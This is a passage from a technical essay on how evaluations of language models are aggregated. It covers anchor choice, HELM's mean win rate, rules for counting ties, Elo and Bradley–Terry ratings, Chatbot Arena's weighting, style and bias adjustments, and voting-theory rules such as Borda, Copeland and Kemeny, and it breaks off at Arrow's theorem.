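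Because of the lost information, an evaluator needs more prompts. If one model does better than another on 55% of the prompts that separate them, the evaluator needs 617 such prompts for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level. That takes 1,012 prompts in total with the most informative anchor and 1,372 with o3, but the benchmark has only 750. If the better model does better on 60% of the separating prompts, the totals fall to 251 and 341.

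More prompts may not make an extreme anchor reliable. As the number of prompts grew to about 600, the average anchor came to agree with human voters nearly as well as the round robin did, but o3 stayed far behind. This suggests that a very strong anchor also changes what the win rate measures, as when A got credit only for its two excellent replies against the anchor scoring 8. A middling anchor is therefore best only for reproducing the round robin. An evaluator who mainly cares about avoiding poor replies could reasonably choose a weak anchor.

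Whether an anchor is middling also depends on the models it is compared with. As new models improve, an anchor that was once in the middle falls towards the bottom, and replacing it makes old and new win rates incomparable. Don-Yehiya and colleagues recommend testing candidate anchors on a small sample first. With eight or more models, estimates of each anchor's informativeness from just ten prompts had a correlation above 0.91 with those from the full data.

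They also point out that some studies use an outside anchor without needing one. With three alignment methods, comparing all three pairs takes as many verdicts as comparing each method with a fourth system. A study that only tests whether a new method beats existing ones can use the new method as the anchor, as long as nobody uses the results to rank the existing methods against one another.

### HELM's mean win rate

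HELM, a Stanford benchmark that tests models on many different tasks, compared each model with all the others. Its mean win rate is the share of other models that a model outscores on a task, averaged over tasks. In *HELM Lite*, Liang, Mai and colleagues explain that they chose this measure because the tasks have different measures of success. Averaging those measures is "dubious semantically", whereas outscoring another model means the same thing on any task. They acknowledge that the result depends on which models are in the comparison.

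Perlitz and colleagues (2024) showed in *Efficient Benchmarking (of Language Models)* that the top two models on the leaderboard swapped places depending on whether a weaker model, Cohere Medium, was included. The top two were an OpenAI model and Cohere's largest model.

The same thing can happen to B and C. Suppose B's developer also enters a weaker version, B-lite, which scores 5 on every prompt.

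| Wins, with ties as half | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three methods, out of 10 | 4 | 5 | **6** |
| With B-lite added, out of 15 | 7 | **10** | 9 |

B moves from second to first because it beats its weaker sibling on every prompt, while C beats that sibling on only three. Perlitz and colleagues expect this to be common because developers usually release a model in several sizes with similar strengths. A dishonest developer could exploit this effect by submitting many slightly damaged copies of its own model. Under the share-based scoring described earlier, however, adding a copy of A lowered A's rank.

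HELM's more recent leaderboards, such as Stanford CRFM's *HELM Arabic* (2025), report mean scores instead of mean win rates. Stanford CRFM introduced the change in early 2025 on a leaderboard called HELM Capabilities, explaining that the mean win rate depends on the set of models and that tiny differences in task scores can reverse ranks.

Another HELM leaderboard, for tasks with very long inputs, publishes its scores on all five tasks, so we can calculate both numbers. These are the top five of its 11 models by mean score. Ties again count as half a win.

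| Model | Mean score | Mean win rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | **0.588** | **92%** |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.530 | 65% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.527 | 70% |
| Palmyra X5 | 0.525 | 67% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.519 | 72% |

The leader is the same, but GPT-4.1 mini and Llama 4 Maverick swap second and fifth place. HELM's second reason is illustrated by one retrieval task, where Gemini 2.0 Flash, Maverick and GPT-4.1 scored 0.216, 0.215 and 0.214, which gave them nine, eight and seven wins out of ten. With only 100 prompts per task, such small differences are almost certainly noise.

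The mean score, by contrast, gives too little weight to tasks on which models' scores fall in a narrow range. On a novel-summarising task, all 11 models scored between 0.110 and 0.176, so the best summariser gained very little in the overall average. The mean win rate gives that task the same influence as any other. A model's score on HELM therefore no longer depends on which other models are included, but the average now has the problem of unequal units that Liang and colleagues wanted to avoid. That seems a good trade for a public leaderboard, because a developer can't change a rival's mean score by entering more models.

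### Four ways to count a tie

Suppose a judge compares methods X and Y separately against the same baseline on 100 prompts. X wins 30, loses 10 and ties 60. Y wins 55, loses 35 and ties 10. The numbers of wins, losses and ties are w, l and t, and their total is n.

| Rule | Formula | X | Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop ties | w / (w + l) | **75%** | 61% |
| Half a win per tie | (w + t/2) / n | 60% | 60% |
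| Count wins alone | w / n | 30% | **55%** |
| Count wins and ties | (w + t) / n | **90%** | 65% |

The half-win rule gives a draw because it depends only on wins minus losses. Its formula is equivalent to

½ + (w − l) / (2n),

and both methods have 20 more wins than losses. Dropping ties uses the ratio of wins to losses, which is 3 for X and about 1.6 for Y. Counting wins alone treats a tie as a loss, and counting wins and ties together treats it as a win. GDPval's headline figure follows the last rule.

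These rules can rank two methods in opposite orders only when one method has both more wins and more losses than the other. If X had more wins and fewer losses than Y on the same prompts, it would lead under all four rules. Readers can check this from the counts of wins, ties and losses, so evaluators should publish those counts alongside any win rate.

When the rules disagree, the choice depends on how much a worse reply matters. Replacing the baseline with X would make 10 replies in 100 worse, and replacing it with Y would make 35 worse, so a hospital might prefer X. Someone who can keep the baseline's answer whenever it is better would get more from Y, which improves on the baseline for 55 prompts.

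### Modelling ties

An evaluator can also model how ties arise. TrueSkill, a rating system designed for matching players on Xbox Live, assumes that the gap in performance between two players follows a bell curve and that a small enough gap produces a draw. For a method and a baseline, let Δ be the method's average lead, σ the spread of the gap from prompt to prompt, and ε the largest gap that the judge calls a tie. Then

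P(win) = 1 − Φ((ε − Δ)/σ)

P(loss) = Φ((−ε − Δ)/σ)

and the remaining probability is a tie. Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z.

When we solve these equations for X and Y, the ranking depends on whether we assume that the two methods have the same spread σ or the same judge's margin ε. If the spread is the same, X's average lead is 0.38σ and Y's is 0.26σ, so X is better, but the margin must then be seven times as wide for X as for Y. If the margin is the same and the spreads differ, X's lead is 0.42ε and Y's is 1.97ε, so Y is far ahead. An equal margin is the more natural assumption when one judge compares both methods with the same baseline. The model removes the need to choose how much a tie is worth, but it still requires an assumption about what causes ties.

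### What ties mean in arena votes

Rating systems usually treat a tie as evidence that two models are equally good. Chatbot Arena's method counts it as both a win and a loss, which pulls the two ratings together. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, tested whether this is justified, using three sets of Arena votes: text chat (106,000 votes), web search (24,000) and images (30,000). Between 30% and 40% of the votes were ties.

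Tang and colleagues tested four rating systems, including Elo, Bradley–Terry and TrueSkill. They went through the votes in order, predicting each result from the current ratings and then updating the ratings. Skipping the update after ties made the predictions more accurate, even though the systems still had to predict ties. The average relative gain ranged from 0.5% for TrueSkill to 3.0% for Elo. Leaving out the same number of votes at random made almost no difference, so the gain didn't come from using less data.

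GPT-4.1 then rated the difficulty and subjectivity of the prompts behind 3,000 votes. Ties were 1.37 times as likely on the easiest prompts and 1.35 times as likely on the most objective ones. The gap between the two models' ratings made hardly any difference, except that ties were slightly rarer among the tenth of votes with the widest gaps. A tie on Arena therefore seems to be better evidence about the prompt than about the models.

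This is a reason to give ties less weight on Arena, where each pair of models is compared on different prompts, though the gains in accuracy are small. It applies less clearly to X and Y. Both were compared with the same baseline on the same prompts, so easy prompts can't explain why X tied 60 times and Y only 10. X's answers may be closer to the baseline's, as could happen after light training.

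Ties from an AI judge can also result from position bias. When Xu and colleagues averaged GPT-3.5 Turbo's verdicts over both orders of the answers, many came out near 50% because the judge had favoured whichever answer was in its preferred position. An evaluator who records these results as ties treats the judge's failure to tell the answers apart as evidence that they are equally good.

### When both answers are bad

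A win rate treats a tie the same way whether the two answers are equally good or equally useless. All the win rates on a leaderboard could also stay the same if every model improved by the same amount.

Arena gives voters a "both are bad" button, which adds an absolute judgment to a relative one. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, model a voter as rejecting both answers when the better one falls below the voter's own threshold. The share of such votes could in principle show how often models give acceptable answers, but shares from different times are comparable only if the threshold stays the same.

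Chen and colleagues studied 1,260,967 votes cast between May 2023 and August 2024 on pairs of models that had not changed. For the same pair, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, from a base that averaged 17.1%. The share rose for all fourteen pairs that met often in both years, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall. Verdicts on which model was better were much steadier, and in 2024 the stronger model's share of the votes that had a winner showed no trend.

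The rise remained after controls for language, content and difficulty, so harder prompts don't seem to explain it. It also appeared among votes from the same network address, at 1.90 points a month, so a change in who voted doesn't explain it either. Rising standards are the most convincing explanation, although the data contain no prompt text and the controls may have missed some changes.

Because standards rose, the share of "both are bad" votes did not fall as models improved. Across the whole site it was 19.4% at the start and 20.6% at the end, although Chen and colleagues estimate that a typical model from August 2024 would score about 78% against a typical model from May 2023.

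The drift can also affect a win rate, depending on the tie rule. Suppose a model wins 60% of the votes that have a winner, and the only other votes are "both are bad". If each "both are bad" vote counts as half a win and their share rises from 15.5% to 23.3%, the model's win rate falls from 58.5% to 57.7%, although neither model has changed. If those votes are dropped, the win rate stays at 60%.

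Chen and colleagues use unchanged models as a reference to recover a stable absolute standard. If "both are bad" votes rise by two points in a month for pairs of unchanged models, an evaluator can subtract two points from that month's figure for any other pair. They tested this by estimating the monthly changes from other models' pairs and subtracting them from the figures for each model's own pairs. The average upward trend fell from 1.40 points a month to 0.19. The correction requires a leaderboard to keep collecting votes on old models that few visitors would choose to use.

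## Elo and Bradley–Terry ratings

On a leaderboard built from visitors' votes, new models start with few votes, old ones are removed, and some pairs are rarely or never compared. Elo and Bradley–Terry ratings can still give each system one number because they account for the strength of its opponents.

The idea behind these ratings comes from chess. Zermelo published what we now call the Bradley–Terry model in 1928, and Bradley and Terry rediscovered it in 1952, according to *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023). Chess players still widely use Elo's closely related method.

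### The Elo update

Before two systems meet, their ratings imply an expected result for system i against system k:

E = 1 / (1 + 10^((Rₖ − Rᵢ)/400)).

A lead of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1. After the comparison, i's rating becomes

new Rᵢ = Rᵢ + K × (S − E),

where S is 1 for a win, 0 for a loss and usually ½ for a tie. The opponent's rating moves by the same amount in the other direction.

Suppose two systems start at 1000, K is 32, and each wins one game.

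| | Winner of game 1 | Winner of game 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 1000 | 1000 |
| After game 1 | 1016 | 984 |
| After game 2 | 998.5 | **1001.5** |

Both systems have an expected result of 0.5 in the first game, so the winner gains 16 points. The loser's expected result in the second game is then 0.454, so it gains 17.5 points by winning. It finishes about 3 points ahead, even though each system has one win and one loss.

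Longer runs make the effect much larger. If one system wins the first ten games and the other wins the next ten, the later winner finishes about 130 points ahead, which implies a 68% chance of winning the next game. When two systems with similar ratings play only each other and K is 32, each new game reduces the weight of earlier games by about 9%. A result from 50 games ago has less than 1% of the weight of the latest one.

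A smaller K reduces the problem. With K = 4, the later winner in the two-game example leads by only 0.05 points, but the ratings also take longer to reflect real differences. An evaluator can instead run the calculation many times with the verdicts in random order and average the results, as Dettmers and colleagues did for the Guanaco chatbots.

Angelopoulos, Chiang and Patil, in *Statistical Extensions of the Bradley-Terry and Elo Models*, treat the two methods as versions of one regression. Elo takes a small step after each result, while Bradley–Terry uses all the results at once. Elo never settles on a final answer, which they describe as both its benefit and its drawback. This suits a chess player who improves over the years, but for a trained policy that stays fixed during an evaluation, there is no reason to give later verdicts more weight than earlier ones.

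*Leaderboard Hacking* (2026) points out that Arena's current code computes what people often call Elo ratings by fitting a Bradley–Terry model, which treats the ranked models as unchanging, and then converting the strengths to Elo's range. Angelopoulos and colleagues call this conversion "purely cosmetic".

### The Bradley–Terry fit

Write pᵢₖ for the model's probability that i beats k, cᵢₖ for the number of times i actually beat k, and nᵢₖ for the number of times they met. Leaving ties aside, the fit chooses the strengths θ that make the observed results most probable, by maximising

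log L = Σ (over pairs i, k) [cᵢₖ log pᵢₖ + cₖᵢ log pₖᵢ], with pᵢₖ = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − θₖ)).

Raising θᵢ slightly changes log pᵢₖ at the rate 1 − pᵢₖ and log pₖᵢ at the rate −pᵢₖ. At the maximum these effects balance, so

Σₖ [cᵢₖ(1 − pᵢₖ) − cₖᵢpᵢₖ] = 0, and therefore Σₖ cᵢₖ = Σₖ nᵢₖpᵢₖ.

The left side of the last equation is the number of games i won, and the right side is i's expected number of wins against the same opponents under the fitted model. The fit makes the two equal for every system.

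The fit doesn't have to match the result of each pair. In the five-prompt example, C beat each rival by three prompts to two. The fit puts C 47 Elo points above B, and B 47 above A. It therefore predicts that C wins 2.84 of its five comparisons with B and 3.16 of its five with A, which add up to the six that C actually won.

For a fixed schedule of comparisons, Bradley–Terry ratings depend only on each system's total number of wins. Suppose A beat B, B beat C and C beat A, once each. Reversing all three results changes none of the totals, so it changes none of the ratings. A system's rating therefore depends on how strong its opponents were and how often it won, but not on which opponents it beat. Hamilton and colleagues explain that, conversely, the model must be Bradley–Terry if comparisons are independent given the strengths and the win totals contain all the information about those strengths.

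They also give an argument from maximum entropy. Of the many sets of probabilities that match every system's total, the Bradley–Terry set leaves the individual results as uncertain as the totals allow. This is a good reason to use the model when the totals are all we know. An evaluator with thousands of verdicts knows more, and can also check whether the model fits the results for each pair.

### Why a balanced schedule gives the order of wins

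Suppose every pair of systems meets n times, and the fit gives i a higher strength than k.

1. The fitted chance that i beats k is above one half, so the model expects i to win more of their n games than k does.
2. The chance of beating any third system rises with a system's own strength, so i also has more expected wins than k against every other opponent.
3. Adding over all opponents, i has more expected wins than k.
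4. Expected wins equal observed wins, so i won more games than k.

By the same steps, equal strengths mean equal numbers of wins, so ratings and win counts give the same order. Butler and Whelan (2000), in *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model*, call this a "familiar result".

Ratings and win counts can rank systems differently only if some pairs meet more often than others, some verdicts count more than others, or the rating model includes extra terms, such as one for answer length.

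### An unequal schedule

Suppose that among four systems, only three pairs play each other, for 50 games per pair. X beats W 45 times, Z beats W 49 times, and Y beats Z 30 times.

| System | Games won | Raw win rate | Fitted rating, with W at 0 | Expected win rate if all pairs met equally |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 45 of 50 | **90%** | 382 | 39% |
| Z | 69 of 100 | 69% | 676 | 74% |
| Y | 30 of 50 | 60% | **747** | **83%** |
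| W | 6 of 100 | 6% | 0 | 4% |

Raw win rates rank the top three systems X, Z, Y, but the Bradley–Terry fit reverses that order and puts Y about 365 points above X. The pairings form a chain with no loop, so the fit can match each result exactly, and the gap between two systems that met is 400 × log₁₀(odds). The odds are 9 to 1 for X over W (382 points), 49 to 1 for Z over W (676 points), and 1.5 to 1 for Y over Z (70 points). Y's lead over X is therefore 676 + 70 − 382, or about 365 points.

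X's 90% came entirely from games against the weakest system, so the fitted order is much more believable than the raw one. The size of Y's lead is less trustworthy. If Z had beaten W 47 times instead of 49, Y's lead over X would have been 167 points, because a few games change the odds a great deal when results are lopsided. A record of 49 wins and 1 loss gives odds of 49 to 1, while 47 wins and 3 losses give about 16 to 1.

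If Z had won all 50 games, the fit would have had no finite solution. Butler and Whelan cite Ford's 1957 proof that finite ratings exist if and only if the systems cannot be split into two groups where one won every game against the other. Here Y and Z would form one group and X and W the other, and the model would put an infinite gap between them. This can easily happen when an evaluator has few verdicts or one very weak system.

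Butler and Whelan suggest reporting each system's average predicted chance of beating the others, shown in the last column. It stays finite even when the ratings don't, and it is easier to understand than a rating. It still depends on the model, which predicts that Y would beat X 89% of the time although the two were never compared directly.

### How Arena weights its votes

Arena uses Bradley–Terry because it is well established for paired comparisons, quick to compute and easy to extend. Several of the extensions can change how models rank.

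On 23 July 2025, Arena began weighting votes in inverse proportion to how often the models involved appear, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog*. New models have had less time to receive votes, and retired models no longer receive any. *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (2026) similarly weights each vote in its analysis of Arena data by the inverse frequency of the pair of models compared.

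If the Bradley–Terry model were exactly right, any set of positive weights would lead to the same strengths, given enough votes. If the model is only approximately right, the weights partly determine the winner. Suppose D beats F in 60% of their games, F beats H in 90%, and D beats H in 60%.

| Games | Leader | Lead in Elo points |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 between D and F, 100 in each other pair | D | 57 |
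| The same results, with equal weight for each pair | F | 25 |

In the first row, D leads mainly because the fit has to match its many wins over F. In the second, F's strong record against H counts as much as its losses to D. When every pair has met, giving each pair equal weight makes the schedule balanced, so the fit ranks systems by average head-to-head win rate, which is 65% for F, 60% for D and 25% for H. Equal weighting seems the better choice for a leaderboard, because how often two models are compared is weak evidence of which is better. Equal weighting can't help with pairs that never met, such as X and Y.

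Weighting also makes the ratings more sensitive to chance results in pairs with few votes, because each of those pairs now has as much influence as a pair with many. Arena reported wider confidence intervals and more tied ranks after the change, but named no models that had swapped places.

### Adjusting for style

Style adjustment has produced the clearest changes in rank. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, introduced it in August 2024 to find out how much of a model's score came from long, heavily formatted answers. They added four terms to the fit, for differences in length and in the numbers of headers, bold passages and lists:

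log-odds that i beats k = θᵢ − θₖ + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄.

Each z measures how much more of a feature i's answer has, and each γ measures how much that feature helps win votes. For length, z starts as the difference in tokens divided by the sum, so a 20-token difference counts for much more between answers of 20 and 40 tokens than between answers of 500 and 520.

This can reverse a ranking. Suppose one system's answers are always three times as long as another's, which makes z equal to 0.5. If γ is 1, length alone adds 0.5 to the longer system's log-odds. If that system wins 60% of the votes, its log-odds are 0.41, so the fit puts its strength 0.09 below the other's, or about 16 Elo points, and it ranks second despite winning most of the votes. γ has to be estimated from comparisons in which lengths vary, because these two systems alone can't separate the effect of length from the effect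 of quality.

On Arena, length had by far the largest effect of the four. Li and colleagues report that GPT-4o mini and Grok-2 mini fell below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude Opus and Llama 3.1 405B rose substantially. On the harder prompts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet moved into a tie for first place and Llama 3.1 405B rose to third. Both rankings used the same votes, so the aggregation rule caused these reversals.

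Which ranking is better depends on whether the extra length was useful. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their data are observational and that longer answers may also have more substance. A model that explains its reasoning step by step writes longer answers, and people may prefer them because they are better. In that case, adjusting for length would unfairly lower the model's rating. Randomly varying the length of answers without changing their content would be a stronger test, and Li and colleagues hope to run randomised trials.

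Other evaluators have chosen different terms. *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, by Chen, Chiang and colleagues, extended Arena's method to emojis and emotional tone. The ranking method in Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025) controls for length, formatting and loading time. In August 2025, Arena made an unadjusted fit the default on its Search leaderboard after finding that style affected votes differently there. Evaluators who add a term are judging that a feature should not count as quality, which can't be determined from the votes alone.

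### The bias terms of May 2026

The newest terms deal with a new source of votes. In March 2026 Arena began turning 10% of its direct chats, in which a visitor talks to a single model, into comparisons between two randomly chosen models. It started counting these votes on 12 May, after finding that visitors were biased towards the answer on the left and towards models from the same organisation as the model that had written the earlier part of the conversation.

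Arena added one term for each bias to the fits for its text, vision, search and document leaderboards. The term for position has the same form as home advantage in sport. In the version that Butler and Whelan describe, a home team of strength πᵢ beats a visitor of strength πₖ with probability

γπᵢ / (γπᵢ + πₖ),

where γ is above 1 if playing at home helps.

The position term should rarely change the order of models if each model appears on the left about half the time. The organisation term could matter more, because a company whose models are popular in direct chat will have more conversations in which its other models start with an advantage. Randomly assigning the two new models therefore doesn't cancel that advantage.

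Arena expected scores to "shift slightly" as it added older votes of this kind, and reported no changes in rank. Even if some models did move, the bias terms might not be the reason, because the new votes also came from longer and harder conversations, with more coding.

LMArena (now Arena) released its ranking code as an open-source package, Arena-Rank, along with several sets of votes. Anyone can fit the same votes with and without a given term and see which models change rank. Publishing that comparison with each change of method would be more useful to readers than a general statement that scores may change.

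### From ratings to ranks

Turning ratings into ranks takes one more rule, and Arena changed that rule in November 2025. Under the earlier rule, a model's rank was one plus the number of models that were clearly better, meaning that the bottom of their confidence interval was above the top of its own. Several models could share first place. Arena now gives each model a unique rank by score and shows a rank spread beside it:

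best rank = 1 + number of other models whose lower end is above this model's upper end

worst rank = 1 + number of other models whose upper end is above this model's lower end.

Suppose three models have these scores.

| Model | Score | Interval | Old rank | New rank | Rank spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1500 | 1495–1505 | 1 | 1 | 1–2 |
| Second | 1492 | 1486–1498 | 1 | 2 | 1–2 |
| Third | 1480 | 1476–1484 | 3 | 3 | 3–3 |

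The second model drops from joint first to second although its score and interval haven't changed. A company could have advertised it as number one under the old rule but not under the new one.

Arena treats models with overlapping spreads as tied. This test is cautious, because two intervals can overlap even when the difference between the models is statistically significant. If the errors in the first two scores are independent and these are 95% intervals, the margin of error for the 8-point gap is √(5² + 6²), or 7.8 points, so the first model's lead is just significant. An evaluator who cares about one pair should therefore calculate an interval for the difference between the two scores.

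### Two votes out of 57,477

Huang and colleagues found that deleting two votes changes the top model on Chatbot Arena. This can happen partly because the ratings are fitted so that each model's expected wins equal its observed wins. Deleting a loss leaves a model's observed wins unchanged but lowers its expected wins by its predicted chance of winning that game, which is nearly 1 against a very weak opponent. The model then has almost one more win than expected, so its rating has to rise.

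The rise is tiny. For a model with 5,000 votes, most of them against opponents it beats about 70% of the time, deleting two losses to those opponents would add roughly a third of an Elo point. This can change the leader only if the top two models are almost exactly tied.

Huang and colleagues confirmed that the leader is easier to displace when the top models are closely rated. When they removed every vote involving the runner-up, changing the leader took 38 deletions instead of two. When they removed the models in second to fifth place, it took 63. They also ran the search on other leaderboards and on two sports.

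| Dataset | Deletions that change the leader | Comparisons | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena, human judges | 2 | 57,477 | 0.003% |
| NBA basketball | 17 | 109,892 | 0.02% |
| Chatbot Arena, AI judge | 9 | 49,938 | 0.02% |
| Vision Arena | 28 | 29,845 | 0.09% |
| WebDev Arena | 18 | 10,501 | 0.17% |
| Search Arena | 61 | 24,469 | 0.25% |
| MT-Bench, AI judge | 40 | 2,400 | 1.7% |
| ATP tennis | 6 | 278 | 2.2% |
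| MT-Bench, human judges | 92 | 3,355 | 2.7% |

The top team's position in basketball rankings is about as fragile as the top model's position in Chatbot Arena's AI-judged rankings, even though basketball results involve no careless voters or badly written prompts. Huang and colleagues suggest that MT-Bench's rankings are less fragile because it has expert judges and carefully designed questions. That may be part of the reason, but MT-Bench also has only six models, so two are less likely to be nearly tied at the top.

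Huang and colleagues refitted the model after each search to confirm that the leader had changed. The search can miss a smaller set of votes whose removal would also change the leader, so these numbers are upper limits on how many deletions are needed.

Random deletions are much less harmful. When Huang and colleagues deleted a random 1% of the Chatbot Arena votes, about 575 of them, the leader stayed the same in 77 of 100 trials. When they deleted 0.1%, it stayed the same in 97% of trials. On the other eight datasets, deleting a random 1% never changed the leader. Ranks based on confidence intervals were somewhat harder to change than ranks based on scores alone, but deleting 29 chosen votes still changed which models shared first place on Chatbot Arena.

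The study is good evidence that first place on a leaderboard may mean very little when the second model is close behind. It isn't evidence against Bradley–Terry in particular, because simply counting wins has the same problem. In a balanced round robin where the leader is one win ahead, deleting two of its wins also changes the winner under that method.

It also doesn't show that the two votes were mistakes. GPT-5.1's judgments differed from both votes, and in one case it rated the losing answer as the only one that properly addressed a request for C++ projects. But deleting votes because they are surprising will make the favourites look stronger than they are.

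### One strength per system

Bradley–Terry's main assumption is that one number per system is enough to predict every pairing. If so, odds multiply along a chain:

odds(i beats k) = odds(i beats j) × odds(j beats k).

Hamilton and colleagues show that this rule implies the Bradley–Terry model, so testing the rule tests the model. They also describe Jech's defence of the rule, which supposes that i and k can be compared only through j. We count a win for i over k when i beats j and j beats k, a win for k when k beats j and j beats i, and nothing otherwise. The odds of i over k are then exactly the product in the formula. Jech called this the "one and only one correct way" to compare records in an incomplete tournament. Hamilton and colleagues rightly call this claim "a little bold", because it assumes that results against j help predict the result between i and k.

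The simplest test of the Bradley–Terry model uses three systems that have all played each other. If A beats B in 60% of 400 games and B beats C in 75% of 400, the odds are 1.5 and 3. Under the model these multiply, so A should beat C with odds of 4.5, or 82% of the time. If A wins only 70% of 400 games against C, the gap between the predicted and observed log-odds is about 3.5 times its standard error, which is too large to be due to chance.

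In *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026) ran a test of this kind on 1.8 million Arena votes. For each pair of models with at least three common opponents, they compared the log-odds from direct votes with the log-odds implied by votes against those opponents. If the Bradley–Terry model is right, the direct log-odds should rise with the implied ones at a slope of 1. They also refitted the ratings with a multiplier on the strength gap for each kind of pair.

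| Relation between the two models | Slope | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated | 0.99 | 1 (reference) |
| Same lab, different generation | 1.10 | 1.12 |
| Same generation, different size | 1.23 | 1.26 |
| Versions of one model | **1.28** | **1.37** |

Giving each model a single strength rating predicts votes well between unrelated models but less well between close relatives, where votes are more one-sided than the ratings predict. For example, based on their results against other models, Llama 3 70B should beat Llama 3 8B in 60.3% of votes, but it won 64.7% of 7,797 direct votes. Multiplying the rating gap by 1.37 turns a predicted 70% into 76%.

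The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. Counting ties as half a win, as Arena does, reduces the multiplier for versions of one model from 1.37 to 1.19. In a smaller set of votes from 2025, the three multipliers were 1.17, 1.15 and 1.24, in the order of the table. Together they differed significantly from 1, but each estimate was uncertain on its own.

A likely explanation is that near-copies have the same strengths and weaknesses, so these cancel out when a voter compares them. Suppose the appeal of each model's answers varies with standard deviation σ, and the variations of two models have correlation ρ. The difference between their answers then has standard deviation

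σ√(2(1 − ρ)).

A high correlation makes this small, so even a slight advantage decides most votes. If unrelated models have a correlation of zero, a multiplier of 1.37 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.47 between versions of one model. Bakshi and colleagues found that pairs with similarly worded answers also had more decisive votes, which fits this explanation but doesn't prove it. Giving each model a single strength can fail in other ways too, such as when wins form a cycle (A beats B, B beats C and C beats A), a problem familiar from voting theory.

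Correcting for which models are related hardly changed Arena's ranking. No model moved by more than 8 points and no two related models swapped places, because about 89% of the votes compared unrelated models. So the ranking can be sound even where the predicted odds are wrong.

Those odds matter more to someone comparing alignment methods. Two policies trained from the same starting model are closely related, so ratings based on their results against other systems will probably make them look too evenly matched. In simulations by Bakshi and colleagues, win rates between related policies estimated from such indirect votes stayed about 2.5 percentage points off, however many votes were used. About 260 votes comparing the two policies directly gave an estimate within 3 points, and more direct votes would reduce the error further.

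## Voting theory: majority winners, cycles and added competitors

Voting theory studies how to combine many rankings into one, and its results apply to evaluations if we treat each prompt as a voter. If a judge compares every pair of answers to a prompt consistently, its choices rank the systems on that prompt, and this ranking serves as the ballot. When several judges assess the same answers, each judge can be a voter instead.

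In the five-prompt example, two ballots rank the methods A, B, C and three rank them C, B, A. C beats each rival on three of the five prompts, so it is the Condorcet winner, the method that beats every other method in a majority of head-to-head comparisons.

### Borda, Copeland and Kemeny

**The Borda count** gives a system one point for every rival ranked below it on a ballot. With M systems, first place earns M − 1 points and last place earns none. A system's points on a ballot therefore equal the number of comparisons it wins on that prompt. Adding over n prompts gives its total wins in a full round robin, so

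average win rate = Borda score / [n(M − 1)].

*Beyond Arrow* (Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues, 2026) points out that win rate and Borda give the same order because the denominator is the same for every system. The win counts of 4, 5 and 6 for A, B and C are also their Borda scores. As we saw, a Bradley–Terry fit to a full round robin gives the same order too.

**The Copeland rule** depends only on which system wins each pairing. A system's score is the number of rivals it beats by majority, minus the number that beat it.

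**The Kemeny rule** chooses the ranking of the systems that disagrees least with the ballots. The disagreement between a ranking and a ballot is the number of pairs of systems they put in opposite orders, added up over all ballots. Finding the ranking with the smallest total takes a lot of computing, since ten systems already have more than 3.6 million possible orders.

Copeland and Kemeny always put a Condorcet winner first if there is one. Borda doesn't.

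### Five votes that split the rules

*Soft Condorcet Optimization for Ranking of General Agents* (Lanctot, Larson and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the disagreement with five new ballots for three systems. Two rank them A, B, C, and three rank them C, A, B.

C beats both A and B by three votes to two, so C is the Condorcet winner. But A beats B on all five ballots.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
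| Wins out of 10 (Borda) | **7** | 2 | 6 |
| Rivals beaten minus rivals lost to (Copeland) | 0 | −2 | **2** |
| Fewest disagreements with this system first (Kemeny) | 5 | 10 | **4** |

Lanctot and colleagues fit Elo to all the results at once, and it ranks A first because A has the highest win rate. A's fitted lead over C is about 53 points, which implies that A would win 58% of its comparisons with C, but A won 40%. Removing B leaves only the comparisons between A and C, where C leads by three to two.

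Soft Condorcet Optimization is a rating method that avoids this result. It looks for ratings θ that put as few verdicts as possible in the wrong order. A verdict that i beats k adds a penalty of

1 / (1 + e^((θᵢ − θₖ)/τ)),

where τ controls how sharply the penalty changes. The penalty is close to 0 when i is rated far above k and close to 1 when i is rated far below. A Bradley–Terry fit has no such upper limit on its penalty. B never beat A, which pushes A far above B, but B beat C twice, and the fit would pay heavily for putting C equally far above B.

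Limiting the penalty protects a Condorcet winner. Write q for the penalty on one verdict that C beats a rival k, and N(C, k) for the number of such verdicts. A verdict the other way has a penalty of 1 − q, so the pair contributes

N(C, k) × q + N(k, C) × (1 − q) = N(k, C) + [N(C, k) − N(k, C)] × q.

If C is the Condorcet winner, the bracketed term is positive for every rival. Raising C's rating then lowers q and therefore the total penalty, so the penalty is smallest when C has the highest permitted rating.

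Finding those ratings is harder because an ordinary step-by-step search can get stuck. Lanctot and colleagues tested one on thousands of real and artificial elections from a public archive. When an election had a Condorcet winner, the search ranked it first in 92% to 100% of cases with up to 500 candidates, depending on the number of candidates, and in 56% of cases with more than 500.

They also tested how well the ratings predicted results in 31,049 games of Diplomacy, a seven-player board game. Of the 21 pairs of players in each game, Soft Condorcet Optimization put 8.10 in the wrong order on average and Elo 8.34. A variant of Soft Condorcet Optimization did slightly better, at 8.05, even though it puts A first in the five-vote case. So the small improvement over Elo is not evidence that majority winners are the right choice.

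### Cycles and Arrow's theorem

Majority comparisons can form a cycle, a serious weakness that Condorcet discovered in 1785. Suppose three systems rank A, B, C on one prompt, B, C, A on a second, and C, A, B on a third. A beats B on two of the three prompts, B beats C on two, and C beats A on two, so no system is best by majority.

AI judges sometimes produce cycles within a single prompt. Here, though, every ballot is consistent and the cycle appears only when we combine the ballots, so a better judge wouldn't remove it.

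Kenneth Arrow asked whether any other rule could do better. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) sets out the conditions he placed on a rule for combining rankings. For an evaluation they become:

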